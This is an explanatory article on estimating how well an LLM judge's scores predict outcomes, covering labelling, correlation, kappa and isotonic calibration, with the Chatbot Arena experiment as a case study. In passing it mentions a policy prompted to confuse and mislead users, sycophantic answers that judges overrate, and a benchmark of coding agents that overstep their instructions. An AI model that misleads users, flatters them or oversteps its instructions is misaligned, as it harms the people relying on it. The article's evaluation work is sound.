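# Estimating how well an automated judge predicts outcomes under a fixed policy

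## What does it mean for a judge to predict outcomes under a fixed policy?

An automated judge is a large language model (LLM) that scores an AI system's responses, a practice usually called "LLM-as-a-judge". Developers use one when the outcome they care about, such as a benefit to the user or a doctor's verdict on medical advice, is too expensive to measure for every response. The judge's scores can differ from that outcome by being too high, being too low or favouring the wrong responses. A common remedy is to measure the outcome for a small random sample of responses and use that sample to estimate how scores relate to outcomes. This is easiest to justify when the system being evaluated does not change between the sampling and the conclusion.

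Suppose an assistant answers 2,000 questions from users. A judge model reads all 2,000 responses and scores each one from 0 (useless) to 1 (excellent). An expert then grades 100 randomly chosen responses on the same scale, leaving the other 1,900 ungraded.

The *policy* is the fixed way the assistant produces responses: one model, with one system prompt (the standing instructions that precede the user's question) and one set of settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random the wording is. The term comes from reinforcement learning and does not refer to rules of conduct. A new system prompt makes a new policy even if the model stays the same. The *judge score*, S, is the number the judge gives a response, and it is easy to obtain. The *outcome*, Y, is the quantity of interest, here the expert's grade, and it is harder to obtain. Each of the 2,000 responses has an outcome, which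 is the grade the expert would give after reading it. An *oracle label* is a recorded value of Y, and the example has 100 of them. "Oracle" means that the analysis treats the label as the truth, though the expert could be wrong.

The company wants to know the *policy value*, the mean outcome that the policy would produce over a stated population of prompts. In symbols, V(π) = E[Y(π)], where π is the policy, Y(π) is the outcome when π writes the response, and E is the mean over the population. The definition has to include the population because the 2,000 questions matter mostly as a sample of a larger set. If they all came in during one week in April, the result describes questions like that week's. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) gives the same caveat about his own case study on a benchmark of exam questions, noting that anyone who generalises beyond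 those questions has to assume that they represent a broader population.

### A table with most of one column missing

When an evaluator can run the policy and collect fresh responses, what remains is a missing-data problem, as Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, put it. Their paper presents a framework for correcting judge scores with a few oracle labels. The project page of the *Causal Judge Evaluation* software shows the typical layout of the data, with a judge score on every row and an oracle label on only some:

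| Prompt | Judge score (S) | Oracle label (Y) |
|---|---|---|
| eval_001 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| eval_002 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| eval_003 | 0.68 | missing |
| eval_004 | 0.79 | missing |

In the running example, the table has 2,000 rows, and the last column is blank in 1,900 of them. If the column were full, the evaluator would only need to average it.

Averaging the 2,000 scores estimates the mean of S, not the mean of Y. Fiedler notes that when a judge only passes or fails responses, the share of passes estimates the judge's own pass rate, which equals the system's true accuracy only in special cases. Collecting more scores doesn't fix this. If the scores are 0.1 higher than the grades on average, the estimate converges to a value 0.1 too high.

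The other shortcut is to ignore the judge and average the 100 grades. This estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over repeated draws of the labels, but it can be noisy. A quantity between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so the mean of 100 such grades has a standard error of at most 0.5/√100 = 0.05, and a 95% interval can extend about 0.10 to either side. That may be too wide for a company deciding whether its assistant meets a required standard. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) note in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that labels alone give a high-variance estimate and judge verdicts alone give a biased one, partly because language models tend to give homogeneous verdicts and avoid the extreme categories. They combine the two sources, using the large set of scores to estimate precisely how the scores are distributed and the small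 set of pairs (S, Y) to estimate what outcome goes with a given score.

### Why the labels have to be random

The 100 labelled rows are useful only to the extent that they resemble the other 1,900, and drawing them at random makes the two groups similar on average. Labels are "missing completely at random" when the decision to label a row depends on neither its outcome nor its score. Chen and colleagues note that a random split into labelled and unlabelled responses meets this condition exactly. Any average over the labelled rows, such as the average of Y − S, therefore has the same expected value as the average over all rows. The average from any one draw will be off by chance, but these errors average out to zero over repeated draws.

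Equal chances of a label are convenient, but it is enough to know the chances. When they vary, Landesberg and Narayan require that the decision to label not depend on Y among rows with the same prompt, response and score, and that every kind of row to which the analysis applies have some chance of a label. Let e be a row's probability of getting a label, and let L be 1 if it got one and 0 otherwise. Then E[L·Y/e] = E[Y]. For example, a labeled row that had a one-in-ten chance of a label counts ten times, which offsets how rarely such rows are labeled.

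In a variant of the example, suppose 1,000 responses score below 0.5 and 1,000 score above it. The evaluator suspects problems among the low scorers, so she labels 80 of them and only 20 of the high scorers, chosen at random within each group. The low group's grades average 0.4 and the high group's average 0.8. The plain average of the 100 grades is 0.48, which underestimates the policy's average grade because 80% of the labels come from the low group, which contains only half the responses. To correct for this, the evaluator can weight each low label by the 12.5 responses it represents and each high label by 50. The estimate is then (80 × 12.5 × 0.4 + 20 × 50 × 0.8) / 2,000 = 0.60.

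Labels collected for convenience can't be corrected this way. If the expert grades the responses that users complained about, the chance of a label depends on the outcome itself, even among responses with the same score. The graded responses are then worse than ungraded ones with similar scores, and the table doesn't show by how much. The first 100 rows of a log are also a poor choice, since they may all come from one morning. If nobody labels any response with a score below 0.2, the data contain no information about the outcomes at those scores, and any curve extended into that region is a guess.

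### What is causal about it

The policy value is the mean outcome we would see if a given policy answered the prompts. For the policy that produced the 2,000 responses, Y(π) is Y and the policy value is E[Y]. Random labelling is enough to estimate it, provided that the prompts represent the stated population and that the judge and its instructions stay the same throughout. Further causal assumptions are needed only when applying the result to another policy whose responses have no labels. The same score might then correspond to a different outcome, which could happen if the new policy writes longer responses and the judge favours length.

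Despite the word "causal", the policy value is not the effect of having the assistant. A claim about benefit in that sense would require a comparison with users who had no assistant, or who used a search engine, and a mean grade of 0.7 involves no such comparison. Landesberg and Narayan treat the judge's score S and the outcome Y as parallel measurements of the same response, one cheap and one expensive, so S does not cause Y. "Predict" here means only that, among the responses of this policy, knowing S tells an evaluator something about Y. A developer who rewrites the system prompt to raise S has created a new policy, and the old relation between S and Y may not hold for it.

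### Tracking, level and mean

Even in this modest sense, "the judge predicts the outcome" can mean three things. It can mean that the score *tracks* the outcome across responses, so that responses with higher scores tend to have higher grades. It can mean that the score has the right *level*, so that responses with a score of 0.8 have a mean grade of 0.8. Or it can mean that the average score gives the right *policy value*. Some of these claims can be true of a judge while others are false. In a toy example, half of the responses have an outcome of 0.4 and half have an outcome of 0.8, so the policy value is 0.6. Three imaginary judges score them as follows.

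| Scoring pattern | Score when Y = 0.4 | Score when Y = 0.8 | Tracks Y? | Right level? | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 0.2 to every outcome | 0.6 | 1.0 | yes | no | 0.8 |
| Gives every response 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | no | yes | 0.6 |
| Stretches the differences | 0.2 | 1.0 | yes | no | 0.6 |

The constant judge's score of 0.6 matches the mean outcome, but it gives good and bad responses the same score. The stretching judge gets the policy value right only because an error of −0.2 on one half of the responses cancels an error of +0.2 on the other. With a different mix of responses, the errors would no longer cancel.

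If the level is right at every score, the mean score always equals the policy value, because the overall mean outcome is a weighted average of the mean outcomes at each score. The stretching judge is a counterexample to the converse, and neither property guarantees tracking.

Which property matters depends on how the judge is used. To pick the better of two responses, its scores need to track outcomes. If every response scoring below 0.5 goes to a human reviewer, the scores need to be at the right level, or at least be off by a known amount. A release criterion such as "mean grade of at least 0.7" requires the policy value. Some of these properties are also easier to fix with labels than others. If labels show that a judge's scores are all exactly 0.2 too high, subtracting 0.2 corrects them completely, but more labels can't help a judge tell responses apart if it gives them all the same score.

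### Confidence intervals and coverage

Any estimate in the running example depends on which 100 responses the random number generator picked. A *confidence interval* expresses that uncertainty as a range, say from 0.62 to 0.70, with a claimed success rate, usually 95%. The success rate describes the procedure that produces the intervals. If the company repeated the whole study many times, with new prompts, new responses and a new draw of labels, and computed an interval each time, *coverage* would be the share of those intervals that contain the true policy value. A procedure that claims 95% coverage but reaches 60% misses the true value in two studies out of five, and a reader can't tell from a single report whether its interval missed. A good method has coverage close to the claimed rate, with intervals as narrow as that allows. High coverage alone isn't enough, because the interval from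 0 to 1 always contains the true value but is useless.

The usual guarantee also assumes that the evaluator fixed the number of labels in advance. An evaluator who keeps collecting labels and stops when the interval looks favourable generally loses that guarantee. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) provides intervals that stay valid no matter when labelling stops.

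Researchers cannot measure coverage from a single study in which the true value is unknown. They need a data set with a label on every response, which gives them the true value. They then hide most of the labels, run the method on what is left, and repeat with a different random selection.

### The Chatbot Arena experiment

Landesberg and Narayan built such a data set from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people chat with anonymous language models. They drew 5,000 opening prompts at random from English conversations and dropped 39 of them, because some of the methods under comparison need the probabilities that a model assigns to a text and those were missing or unreliable. That left 4,961 prompts, and five policies answered every one:

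- *base*: Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, with the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant."
- *clone*: the same model and prompt with a different random seed, which makes it a second run of the base policy more than a new one
- *premium*: the larger Llama 3.1 405B with the same prompt
- *parallel universe*: the base model with a prompt that asks it to imagine varying its responses across parallel universes and to choose the one that does the user most good
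- *unhelpful*: the base model with instructions to confuse and mislead the user

The judge was GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model. The oracle labels came from GPT-5, which cost roughly 16 times as much. Both models received the same instructions to score each response from 0 to 100 for relevance, helpfulness, clarity and completeness, and the researchers rescaled the scores to between 0 and 1. GPT-5 scored each response once, at a temperature of 1.0, so a second pass would have produced somewhat different labels.

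The researchers used about 25,000 fully labelled responses to simulate evaluations with smaller budgets. They varied the sample size from 500 prompts to the full set and the share of visible labels from 5% to 100%. In each setting they ran 13 estimation methods with 50 random seeds, for 16,250 runs in all. With 2,000 prompts and 5% of labels visible, the base policy has 100 labels for 2,000 responses, the same proportions as the running example. For the other four policies, the researchers reused the relation between score and outcome that they had estimated from the base policy's labels. If a method's true coverage is 95% and the repetitions are independent, the standard error of coverage measured over 50 repetitions is about 3 percentage points. Fifty repetitions are therefore enough to identify a method that fails badly, but too few to distinguish 93% from 97% coverage without pooling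 several settings.

No person graded any of these responses. The experiment measures how well a cheap model's scores predict those of a more expensive model from the same company under identical instructions, and the two models probably share some blind spots that a human expert would not. Model verdicts can also differ from people's. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2's preferences between competing responses matched human preferences in 68.34% of cases. GPT-5's score is an adequate outcome Y for testing the statistics, but these differences matter a great deal if the results are used as evidence of what users or experts think.

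## Does the judge's score rise and fall with the outcome?

The labelled sample lets us estimate how strongly a judge's scores track the outcome. Correlation suits graded scores and outcomes, while error rates suit pass/fail verdicts. With 100 labels, some of these estimates are much less certain than they look.

### Correlation

Pearson's correlation coefficient, r, measures how closely the pairs of scores and outcomes follow a straight line:

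r = Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)(Yᵢ − Ȳ) / √[Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)² × Σ(Yᵢ − Ȳ)²]

Here S̄ and Ȳ are the mean score and mean outcome in the labelled sample. The coefficient r is 1 if all the pairs lie on a rising line, −1 if they lie on a falling one, and close to 0 if there is no linear trend. Its square is the share of the variance in outcomes explained by a straight-line fit to the scores. If r = 0.70, then r² = 0.49, and the best-fitting line predicts outcomes in the sample with 49% less squared error than always guessing the mean outcome.

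Suppose the 100 labels in the running example give r = 0.70. Because r cannot exceed 1, its sampling errors are lopsided, so statisticians compute the interval using Fisher's transformation, z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]. The errors in z are roughly normal, with a standard error of 1/√(m − 3) for m labels. Here z is 0.867 and its standard error is 1/√97 = 0.102, so the 95% interval for z runs from 0.668 to 1.066. Converting both ends back gives a correlation between about 0.58 and 0.79, so the share of variance explained could be anywhere from 34% to 62%.

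Fisher's formula assumes that scores and outcomes are roughly bell-shaped. If many scores are identical, an evaluator can use the bootstrap instead. She draws 100 rows with replacement from the 100 labelled rows, recomputes r, repeats this a few thousand times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. The bootstrap also works for measures that have no convenient formula, though its intervals can be too narrow in small samples. Arawjo (2026) tested bootstrap intervals in simulations and advises against most of them below 100 items in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*.

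Pearson's r can understate a relation that always rises but curves. Rank correlations avoid this by using only the order of the values. Spearman's ρ is Pearson's r computed on ranks. Kendall's τ is the share of response pairs that score and outcome put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Neither depends on the size of the gaps between values, so a judge that scores excellent responses only slightly above terrible ones can still have a perfect rank correlation.

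All of these coefficients also depend on how varied the responses are. For example, suppose a judge's scores equal the grade plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the grades have a standard deviation of 0.2, the correlation is 0.89. If the policy is more consistent and its grades have a standard deviation of only 0.05, the same judge has a correlation of 0.45. A correlation therefore describes a judge together with a particular policy and population of prompts.

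### The same correlation at the wrong level

In this invented table, the second judge scores every response 0.2 higher than the first, and the third compresses the first judge's scores into a narrow band near the top of the scale.

| Response | Expert's grade | First judge | Second judge (adds 0.2) | Third judge (0.8 + a tenth of the score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.85 |
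| 3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.87 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.85 |
| Correlation with grade | | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The first judge is exactly right about three responses and has the right mean. The other two are wrong about all five, yet all three judges have the same correlation, because r is computed after subtracting each variable's mean and dividing by its spread. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) first requires a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores and then checks actual agreement, since a judge with r = 1.0 can still be systematically harsh or lenient.

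High agreement doesn't make raw scores safe for statistical tests either. Arawjo simulated experiments in which biased judges scored conditions that did not truly differ. On 1-to-5 ratings, false positives were most common when standard agreement measures were between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers call "almost perfect". A likely reason is that a bias in favour of one condition is easier to mistake for a real difference when the judge's scores contain little random noise.

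### Pairwise agreement in the Arena sample

Tracking can also be described by how often the judge gives the higher score to whichever of two responses has the better outcome. Sood (2026), in *From Scores to Signs*, computed this *pairwise agreement* for a public sample of 1,000 base-policy responses from Landesberg and Narayan's Arena data, 480 of them with a GPT-5 label. The correlation between judge score and label sounds weak at 0.390, but the judge agreed with GPT-5 on the direction of 73.6% of pairwise differences, which sounds fairly good.

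The two figures have different denominators. The correlation uses all 480 responses. These form 114,960 pairs, of which 111,400 remain after removing those in which both responses have the same label. The 73.6% also excludes pairs in which the judge gave both responses the same score, which are common because 61% of its scores were exactly 0.85. When Sood counts each such tie as half right, agreement falls to 64.1%. The two percentages imply that the judge tied on about 40% of the 111,400 pairs, so the 73.6% describes roughly 66,500 of them.

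Correlation and pairwise agreement also have different baselines, since a judge with no information has a correlation of 0 but a pairwise agreement of 50%. For bell-shaped data, a correlation of r implies that a random pair is in the same order on both measures with probability ½ + arcsin(r)/π. For r = 0.39 this is 63%, almost the same as Sood's 64.1%. The judge therefore orders responses about as well as its correlation implies, and the 73.6% looks better mainly because it is on a different scale and leaves out ties.

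Sood concludes that the judge is better at comparing outcomes than at measuring them. The best evidence that it measures them poorly is that its raw scores, used directly as predictions, do slightly worse than a constant guess at the mean label (R² = −0.026). A straight line fitted to the scores would explain 0.39² = 15% of the variance in the labels, so much of the error comes from the level and spacing of the scores, which labels can help correct. The judge was also more reliable about large differences, correctly ordering 82% of pairs whose labels were more than 0.3 apart, excluding ties in its scores.

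Most of these pairs compare answers to different questions, but a developer choosing between policies needs to compare answers to the same question. Sood found 49 such labelled pairs. The judge gave both answers the same score in 23 pairs and ranked 22 of the other 26 correctly (84.6%, 95% interval 66.5% to 93.8%). However, 18 of those 22 were comparisons with the deliberately unhelpful policy. For the clone and parallel-universe policies, the judge was right in only 4 of 8 untied comparisons. Eight comparisons are too few to establish much, but they provide no evidence that the judge can separate policies of similar quality.

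The pairs used to measure pairwise agreement are not independent, because each of the 480 responses appears in hundreds of them. A formula that treats all 66,500 pairs as independent would give a margin of error of about a third of a percentage point, which is far too small. A bootstrap that resamples responses and then rebuilds the pairs avoids this. For the correlation, Fisher's formula gives a confidence interval of 0.31 to 0.46, though this is approximate because many scores are identical.

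### When the outcome is pass or fail

Suppose the expert now only decides whether each response is acceptable, and the judge does the same. *Sensitivity* is the share of acceptable responses that the judge passes, and *specificity* is the share of unacceptable ones that it fails. A judge that passes everything has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. *Youden's J* combines them:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

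J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the outcome. If a share x of responses is truly acceptable, the judge passes a share sensitivity × x + (1 − specificity) × (1 − x), so when x rises by 10 points, the judge's pass rate rises by J × 10 points. The same equation can be solved for x to correct a pass rate. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend J for this reason, or equivalently balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity.

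Each of the two rates is a proportion, and the Wilson interval suits proportions from small samples. For k successes in m trials, with p = k/m and z = 1.96, the interval is

[p + z²/(2m) ± z√(p(1 − p)/m + z²/(4m²))] / (1 + z²/m)

For specificity, m is the number of *unacceptable* responses in the labelled sample, which can be tiny if the policy is good. Say the expert accepts 95 of the 100 labelled responses and rejects 5. The judge passes 86 of the 95 and fails 4 of the 5. Its estimated sensitivity is 0.91 (interval 0.83 to 0.95). Its estimated specificity is 0.80 (interval 0.38 to 0.96), so it might miss most bad responses or hardly any. Even if the judge had failed all 5 unacceptable responses, the interval for specificity would start at 0.57.

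The bootstrap is misleading here because, with five correct verdicts out of five, every resample that contains a bad response gives a specificity of exactly 1, so the interval has zero width. For J, it is better to combine the two Wilson intervals by adding the squared distances from each estimate to its limits and taking the square root. In the example with four correct verdicts, J is 0.71 and its interval runs from 0.27 to 0.87. The interval is this wide almost entirely because there are only five bad responses. Labeling more responses that are likely to be bad would narrow it most, provided the analysis accounts for the unequal chances of selection.

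If the judge gives graded scores, sensitivity and specificity depend on the cut-off for a pass. A *ROC curve* (receiver operating characteristic) plots sensitivity against the false-pass rate, 1 − specificity, at every cut-off. The area under the curve, or *AUC*, is the probability that a random acceptable response scores higher than a random unacceptable one, counting ties as half. This is pairwise agreement for a pass/fail outcome. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means every acceptable response scores higher than every unacceptable one. Adding a constant to all scores doesn't change the AUC, so a judge with a high AUC can still pass nearly everything at a given cut-off. The bootstrap gives an interval for the AUC, but with five unacceptable responses that interval is no more trustworthy than the one for specificity.

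### Cohen's kappa

Many evaluations report plain agreement, the share of responses on which judge and human give the same verdict. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found 13 studies that compared judges with experts this way. Agreement ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%. These figures are hard to interpret alone because if experts accept 83% of responses, a judge that accepts everything also reaches 83% agreement.

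*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. It is κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ), where Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected if the two raters kept their overall pass rates but gave verdicts independently. In the literature review *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026), the author checked an LLM's screening decisions and agreed with it on 48 of 53 records, so Pₒ was 0.906. Pₑ was 0.570, which gives κ = 0.336/0.430 = 0.78.

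Researchers disagree about how robust kappa is when one class is rare. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) chose it on the grounds that it is robust to such imbalance, while Collot and colleagues reject it because it can collapse towards zero. A calculation supports the second view. For a judge with sensitivity and specificity both equal to 0.9, kappa is 0.80 when half the responses are bad but 0.43 when 5% are bad, although the judge is just as good at recognising each kind of response and J remains 0.80.

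Rarity can shrink kappa towards zero, but it can't make kappa negative. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their instructions, reports a kappa of 0.85 for one type of violation but −0.01 and −0.02 for two others, with the same Gemini-3-Flash judge. The paper attributes the negative values largely to the rarity of those violations. But kappa and J always have the same sign, so a negative kappa means that the judge was no better than chance at finding violations on these labels. With so few violations, that may be bad luck, but we also can't rule out from these labels that the judge misses all violations of these two types.

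*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) gives each judge's kappa a 95% bootstrap interval and compares it with the ten kappas between pairs of its five human experts to show what counts as high. This comparison is more informative than a fixed threshold because experts agree less on some tasks. For ordered ratings, the paper uses a weighted kappa, which counts a disagreement more when the two ratings are further apart.

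### Sharper estimates from unlabelled responses

The analysis so far has not used the 1,900 unlabelled responses. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) can use them by combining a few labels with many predictions of the missing ones. Earlier versions handled quantities such as means and regression coefficients. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (Zou, Witten and Williamson, 2026) extends the method to sensitivity, the false-positive rate and the AUC.

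Take the sensitivity of a judge that passes every response with a score above 0.5. The 100 labels give a first estimate, say 0.80. The evaluator then replaces each expert verdict with a predicted probability that the response is acceptable and recomputes the sensitivity as if these predictions were labels. Suppose she gets 0.84 on the 100 labelled responses and 0.81 on all 2,000. The difference suggests that the random draw happened to include too many good responses that are easy to recognise, so the first estimate is probably a little high. The corrected estimate is

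0.80 + ω × (0.81 − 0.84)

With a weight of ω = 0.6, the corrected estimate is 0.78. The weight comes from the data, and it is large when the prediction-based estimate tends to err in the same direction as the label-based one. With a well-chosen weight and a large sample, the corrected estimate is never noisier than the one from labels alone. This holds even when the predictions are inaccurate, though accurate ones reduce the noise more.

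The predictions can even be the judge's own graded scores, because the estimate still rests on the labels and the scores only show how typical the labelled draw was. Using these scores gains nothing for the judge's mean squared error, since a judge compared with its own scores has an error of zero in both groups. Nor does the method help estimate the sensitivity of a judge that gives only pass/fail verdicts, since using the verdicts in place of labels makes its sensitivity 1 by definition in both groups.

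Zou and colleagues tested the method on 6,497 Portuguese wines, using density as a crude test for whether a wine is red. They trained a prediction model on 2,000 wines and hid most of the labels on the rest. The standard error of the estimated sensitivity fell from 0.026 to 0.012, almost as low as full labelling would have given, and the standard errors of the false-positive rate and the AUC also fell by about half. Halving a standard error normally takes four times as many labels. However, the prediction model was almost perfect, with an AUC of 0.996, so a typical judge would save fewer labels. The labelled sample was also several times larger than 100. In their simulations, the confidence intervals had close to the claimed coverage, but with 1,000 labels.

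### Choosing between judges

When two judges score the same labelled responses, an evaluator should compare them response by response. Suppose one judge gives the correct verdict on 80 of 100 responses and another on 70. Treating these as separate samples gives a difference of 10 points with an interval from −2 to 22, which is inconclusive. Both judges were right on 67 of the same responses and wrong on 17, so they differ only on the remaining 16, where the first was right 13 times and the second 3 times. The Bonett–Price interval, which Arawjo recommends for paired pass/fail data, adds 1 to each of these last two counts and 2 to the total before computing the difference. It runs from 2 to 18 points, so the first judge is probably better. For correlations, the evaluator can bootstrap the difference, using the same resampled responses for both judges each time.

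The choice of measure can reverse the result. Collot and colleagues compared two judges on 1,000 responses, 83 of which violated a safety policy:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught, out of 83 | 63 | 47 |
| Acceptable responses wrongly flagged, out of 917 | 133 | 69 |
| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Youden's J | 0.61 | 0.49 |

B has the higher accuracy, but a judge that never flags anything would score even higher, at 0.92. A has the higher J, and Collot and colleagues call it the better choice for comparing how often different models violate the policy. If two models' true violation rates differ by 4 points, the rates measured with A would differ by about 2.5 points, and those measured with B by about 2.0.

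That argument leaves out noise. A flags more responses than B, so its flag rate varies more from sample to sample. Dividing each J by the standard deviation of the judge's verdicts gives 1.55 for A and 1.53 for B, so they would need almost the same number of responses to detect a given difference. In the paper's second example, one judge has the higher J, 0.225 against 0.20, but the other scores higher after the same division. J is a sensible guide to how much of a real difference shows up in the verdicts, but it isn't enough to rank judges whose J values are close.

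Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges with random error rates. Balanced accuracy picked the judge that ranked five models best 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1, a common measure that ignores correctly passed responses. The simulation gave each judge the same error rates on every model, which favours J. A judge that is more lenient towards one model's style could have a high J and still rank the models wrongly.

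When an evaluator compares many judges and picks the one with the highest observed accuracy, that accuracy tends to be an overestimate because the judge was chosen partly for luck. If ten judges all have a true accuracy of 80%, each observed accuracy on 100 labels has a standard error of 4 points, and the best of the ten would score about 86% on average if their sampling errors were independent. Testing the judges on the same responses correlates these errors, which reduces the overestimate but doesn't remove it. The same problem arises when an evaluator rewrites one judge's instructions ten times and keeps the best version.

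Arawjo gives an example with real data, in which eight prompts for a small model were compared on sorting support tickets. Picking the prompt that scored highest on 20 random tickets gave a suboptimal one 43% of the time. With intervals wide enough to allow for all 28 pairwise comparisons, even the worst prompt could be ruled out in only 3% of samples of 20 tickets, but in 97% of samples of 80.

The remedy is to choose or tune the judge on one set of labels and measure it on another. Arawjo counts even informal changes as tuning, such as adjusting the judge's prompt after reading its disagreements with people. Splitting a small set of labels makes the estimate less precise. If 50 of the 100 labels are used to choose the judge and the other 50 again give a correlation of 0.70, the interval widens from 0.58–0.79 to 0.52–0.82.

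## Does a given score correspond to the right outcome level?

A correlation of 0.70 leaves open whether the judge's scores are too high or too low. The evaluator can check this with the same 100 labels by subtracting each score from the expert's grade. This difference, Y − S, is the *raw residual*. Its mean over all the policy's responses is the judge's *raw bias*:

raw bias = E[Y − S]

A negative mean residual means the judge is too generous on average. Suppose the 100 residuals have a mean of −0.11 and a standard deviation of 0.194. The standard error of the mean is 0.194/√100 = 0.0194, and the 95% interval is −0.11 ± 1.96 × 0.0194, or −0.148 to −0.072. The judge overrates this policy's responses by roughly 0.07 to 0.15 on average.

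A sample of 100 labels measures the bias more precisely when the scores and grades are more strongly correlated. If both have a standard deviation of 0.25 and their correlation is 0.70, the differences between them have a standard deviation of √(0.25² + 0.25² − 2 × 0.70 × 0.25²) = 0.194, as above. If the correlation were 0.39, that standard deviation would be 0.276, and the margin of error would grow from 0.038 to 0.054.

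The mean residual gives little information about any single response. If the residuals are roughly bell-shaped, a judge with these figures still underrates about 29% of responses.

### Bias that changes with the score

The bias may also differ between low and high scores. The *calibration function* describes the level at each score separately:

f(s) = E[Y | S = s]

For a score s, f(s) is the mean outcome among the policy's responses that received that score. If f(0.8) = 0.65, responses with a score of 0.8 have a mean outcome of 0.65. A judge has the right level at every score when f(s) = s for all s.

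Like the stretching judge in the earlier toy example, the judge in this invented sample is wrong at both ends but has no bias overall:

| Labelled responses | Number | Mean score | Mean grade | Mean residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-scoring half | 50 | 0.35 | 0.45 | +0.10 |
| Higher-scoring half | 50 | 0.85 | 0.75 | −0.10 |
| All | 100 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |

Noise alone produces this pattern, even if the judge has no systematic preference. A very high score is probably partly luck, so the response's grade will tend to be closer to the average. With a correlation of 0.70 and equal standard deviations, the best-fitting line rises by only 0.07 in grade for every 0.1 in score. In the running example, the mean residual is therefore about −0.17 for responses scoring 0.2 above average and about −0.05 for those scoring 0.2 below. Subtracting 0.11 from every score would fix the mean but leave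 the high scores 0.06 too high and the low ones 0.06 too low.

To detect errors that cancel in this way, Landesberg and Narayan suggest sorting the labelled responses by score, dividing them into tenths and checking the mean residual in each. With 100 labels, each tenth has only ten responses, and its mean residual has a margin of error of about 0.13, so the check would detect only large biases. Ten checks at the 95% level also have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm, if they are independent. Dividing the responses into thirds is more realistic for a sample this small.

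### Isotonic regression

A smoother estimate of f requires an assumption about its shape. *Isotonic regression* assumes only that f never falls as the score rises. Among all such functions, it picks the one that minimises the squared error on the labelled sample, Σ(Yᵢ − f(Sᵢ))².

The *pool-adjacent-violators algorithm* finds this function by averaging neighbouring labels that are in the wrong order. Suppose six responses have scores of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and their grades in the same order are 0.2, 0.5, 0.4, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.9. The algorithm goes through the grades from left to right:

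1. The grade rises from 0.2 to 0.5, so both stay as they are.
2. The next grade, 0.4, is below 0.5. The algorithm replaces both with their mean, 0.45, which is still above 0.2.
3. The next grade, 0.7, is above 0.45 and stays.
4. The next grade, 0.6, is below 0.7, so both become 0.65, which is still above 0.45.
5. The last grade, 0.9, is above 0.65 and stays.

The fitted values are 0.2, 0.45, 0.45, 0.65, 0.65 and 0.9. If a merged value falls below the one before it, the merging continues backwards. If the fourth grade had been 0.1 instead of 0.7, it would have joined the pair at 0.45, and all three would have become (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.1)/3 = 0.33.

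Because each group of merged labels keeps its own mean, the overall mean stays at 0.55 after the fit. This is guaranteed only for the labelled responses. The other 1,900 may have a somewhat different mix of scores, which matters when the evaluator uses f to correct the policy's average. A function of the score alone must give responses with the same score the same fitted value, so the fit starts by averaging their labels. For example, all the Arena responses that tied at 0.85 must get the same fitted value.

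Assuming a rising function means the evaluator doesn't have to choose a formula for the curve or the width of any bins. It also averages out some noise. Among the six labelled responses, the one scored 0.4 has a grade of 0.5 and the one scored 0.5 has a grade of 0.4. Isotonic regression treats this reversal as chance. Landesberg and Narayan describe the assumption as a choice that stabilises the estimate and prevents a higher score from getting a lower calibrated value. Their argument that the average is unbiased does not depend on this assumption.

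The fit is least reliable at its ends. The lowest fitted value is the smallest of the running averages that start from the lowest score (the first label alone, the mean of the first two, and so on). Picking the smallest of several noisy averages tends to give a value that is too low, and the highest fitted value tends to be too high for the same reason. In the example, each end value depends on a single grade.

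A harder problem arises if the true mean grade falls over some range as the judge's score rises. Landesberg and Narayan give the example of sycophantic responses, which open with phrases like "You're absolutely right!" and can score well while being of little use. Suppose equal numbers of responses score 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and their true mean grades are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.5 because flattery is common among the highest-scoring responses. Isotonic regression merges the last two groups and gives 0.4, 0.6 and 0.6. The overall mean is right, but the middle group is 0.1 too low and the top group 0.1 too high, and more labels would not fix these errors. If grades fell steadily as scores rose, the fit would be a flat line at the mean grade, which is also what a judge with no information would tend to produce. An evaluator who sees a long flat stretch should therefore look at the unsmoothed labels to tell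 these two cases apart.

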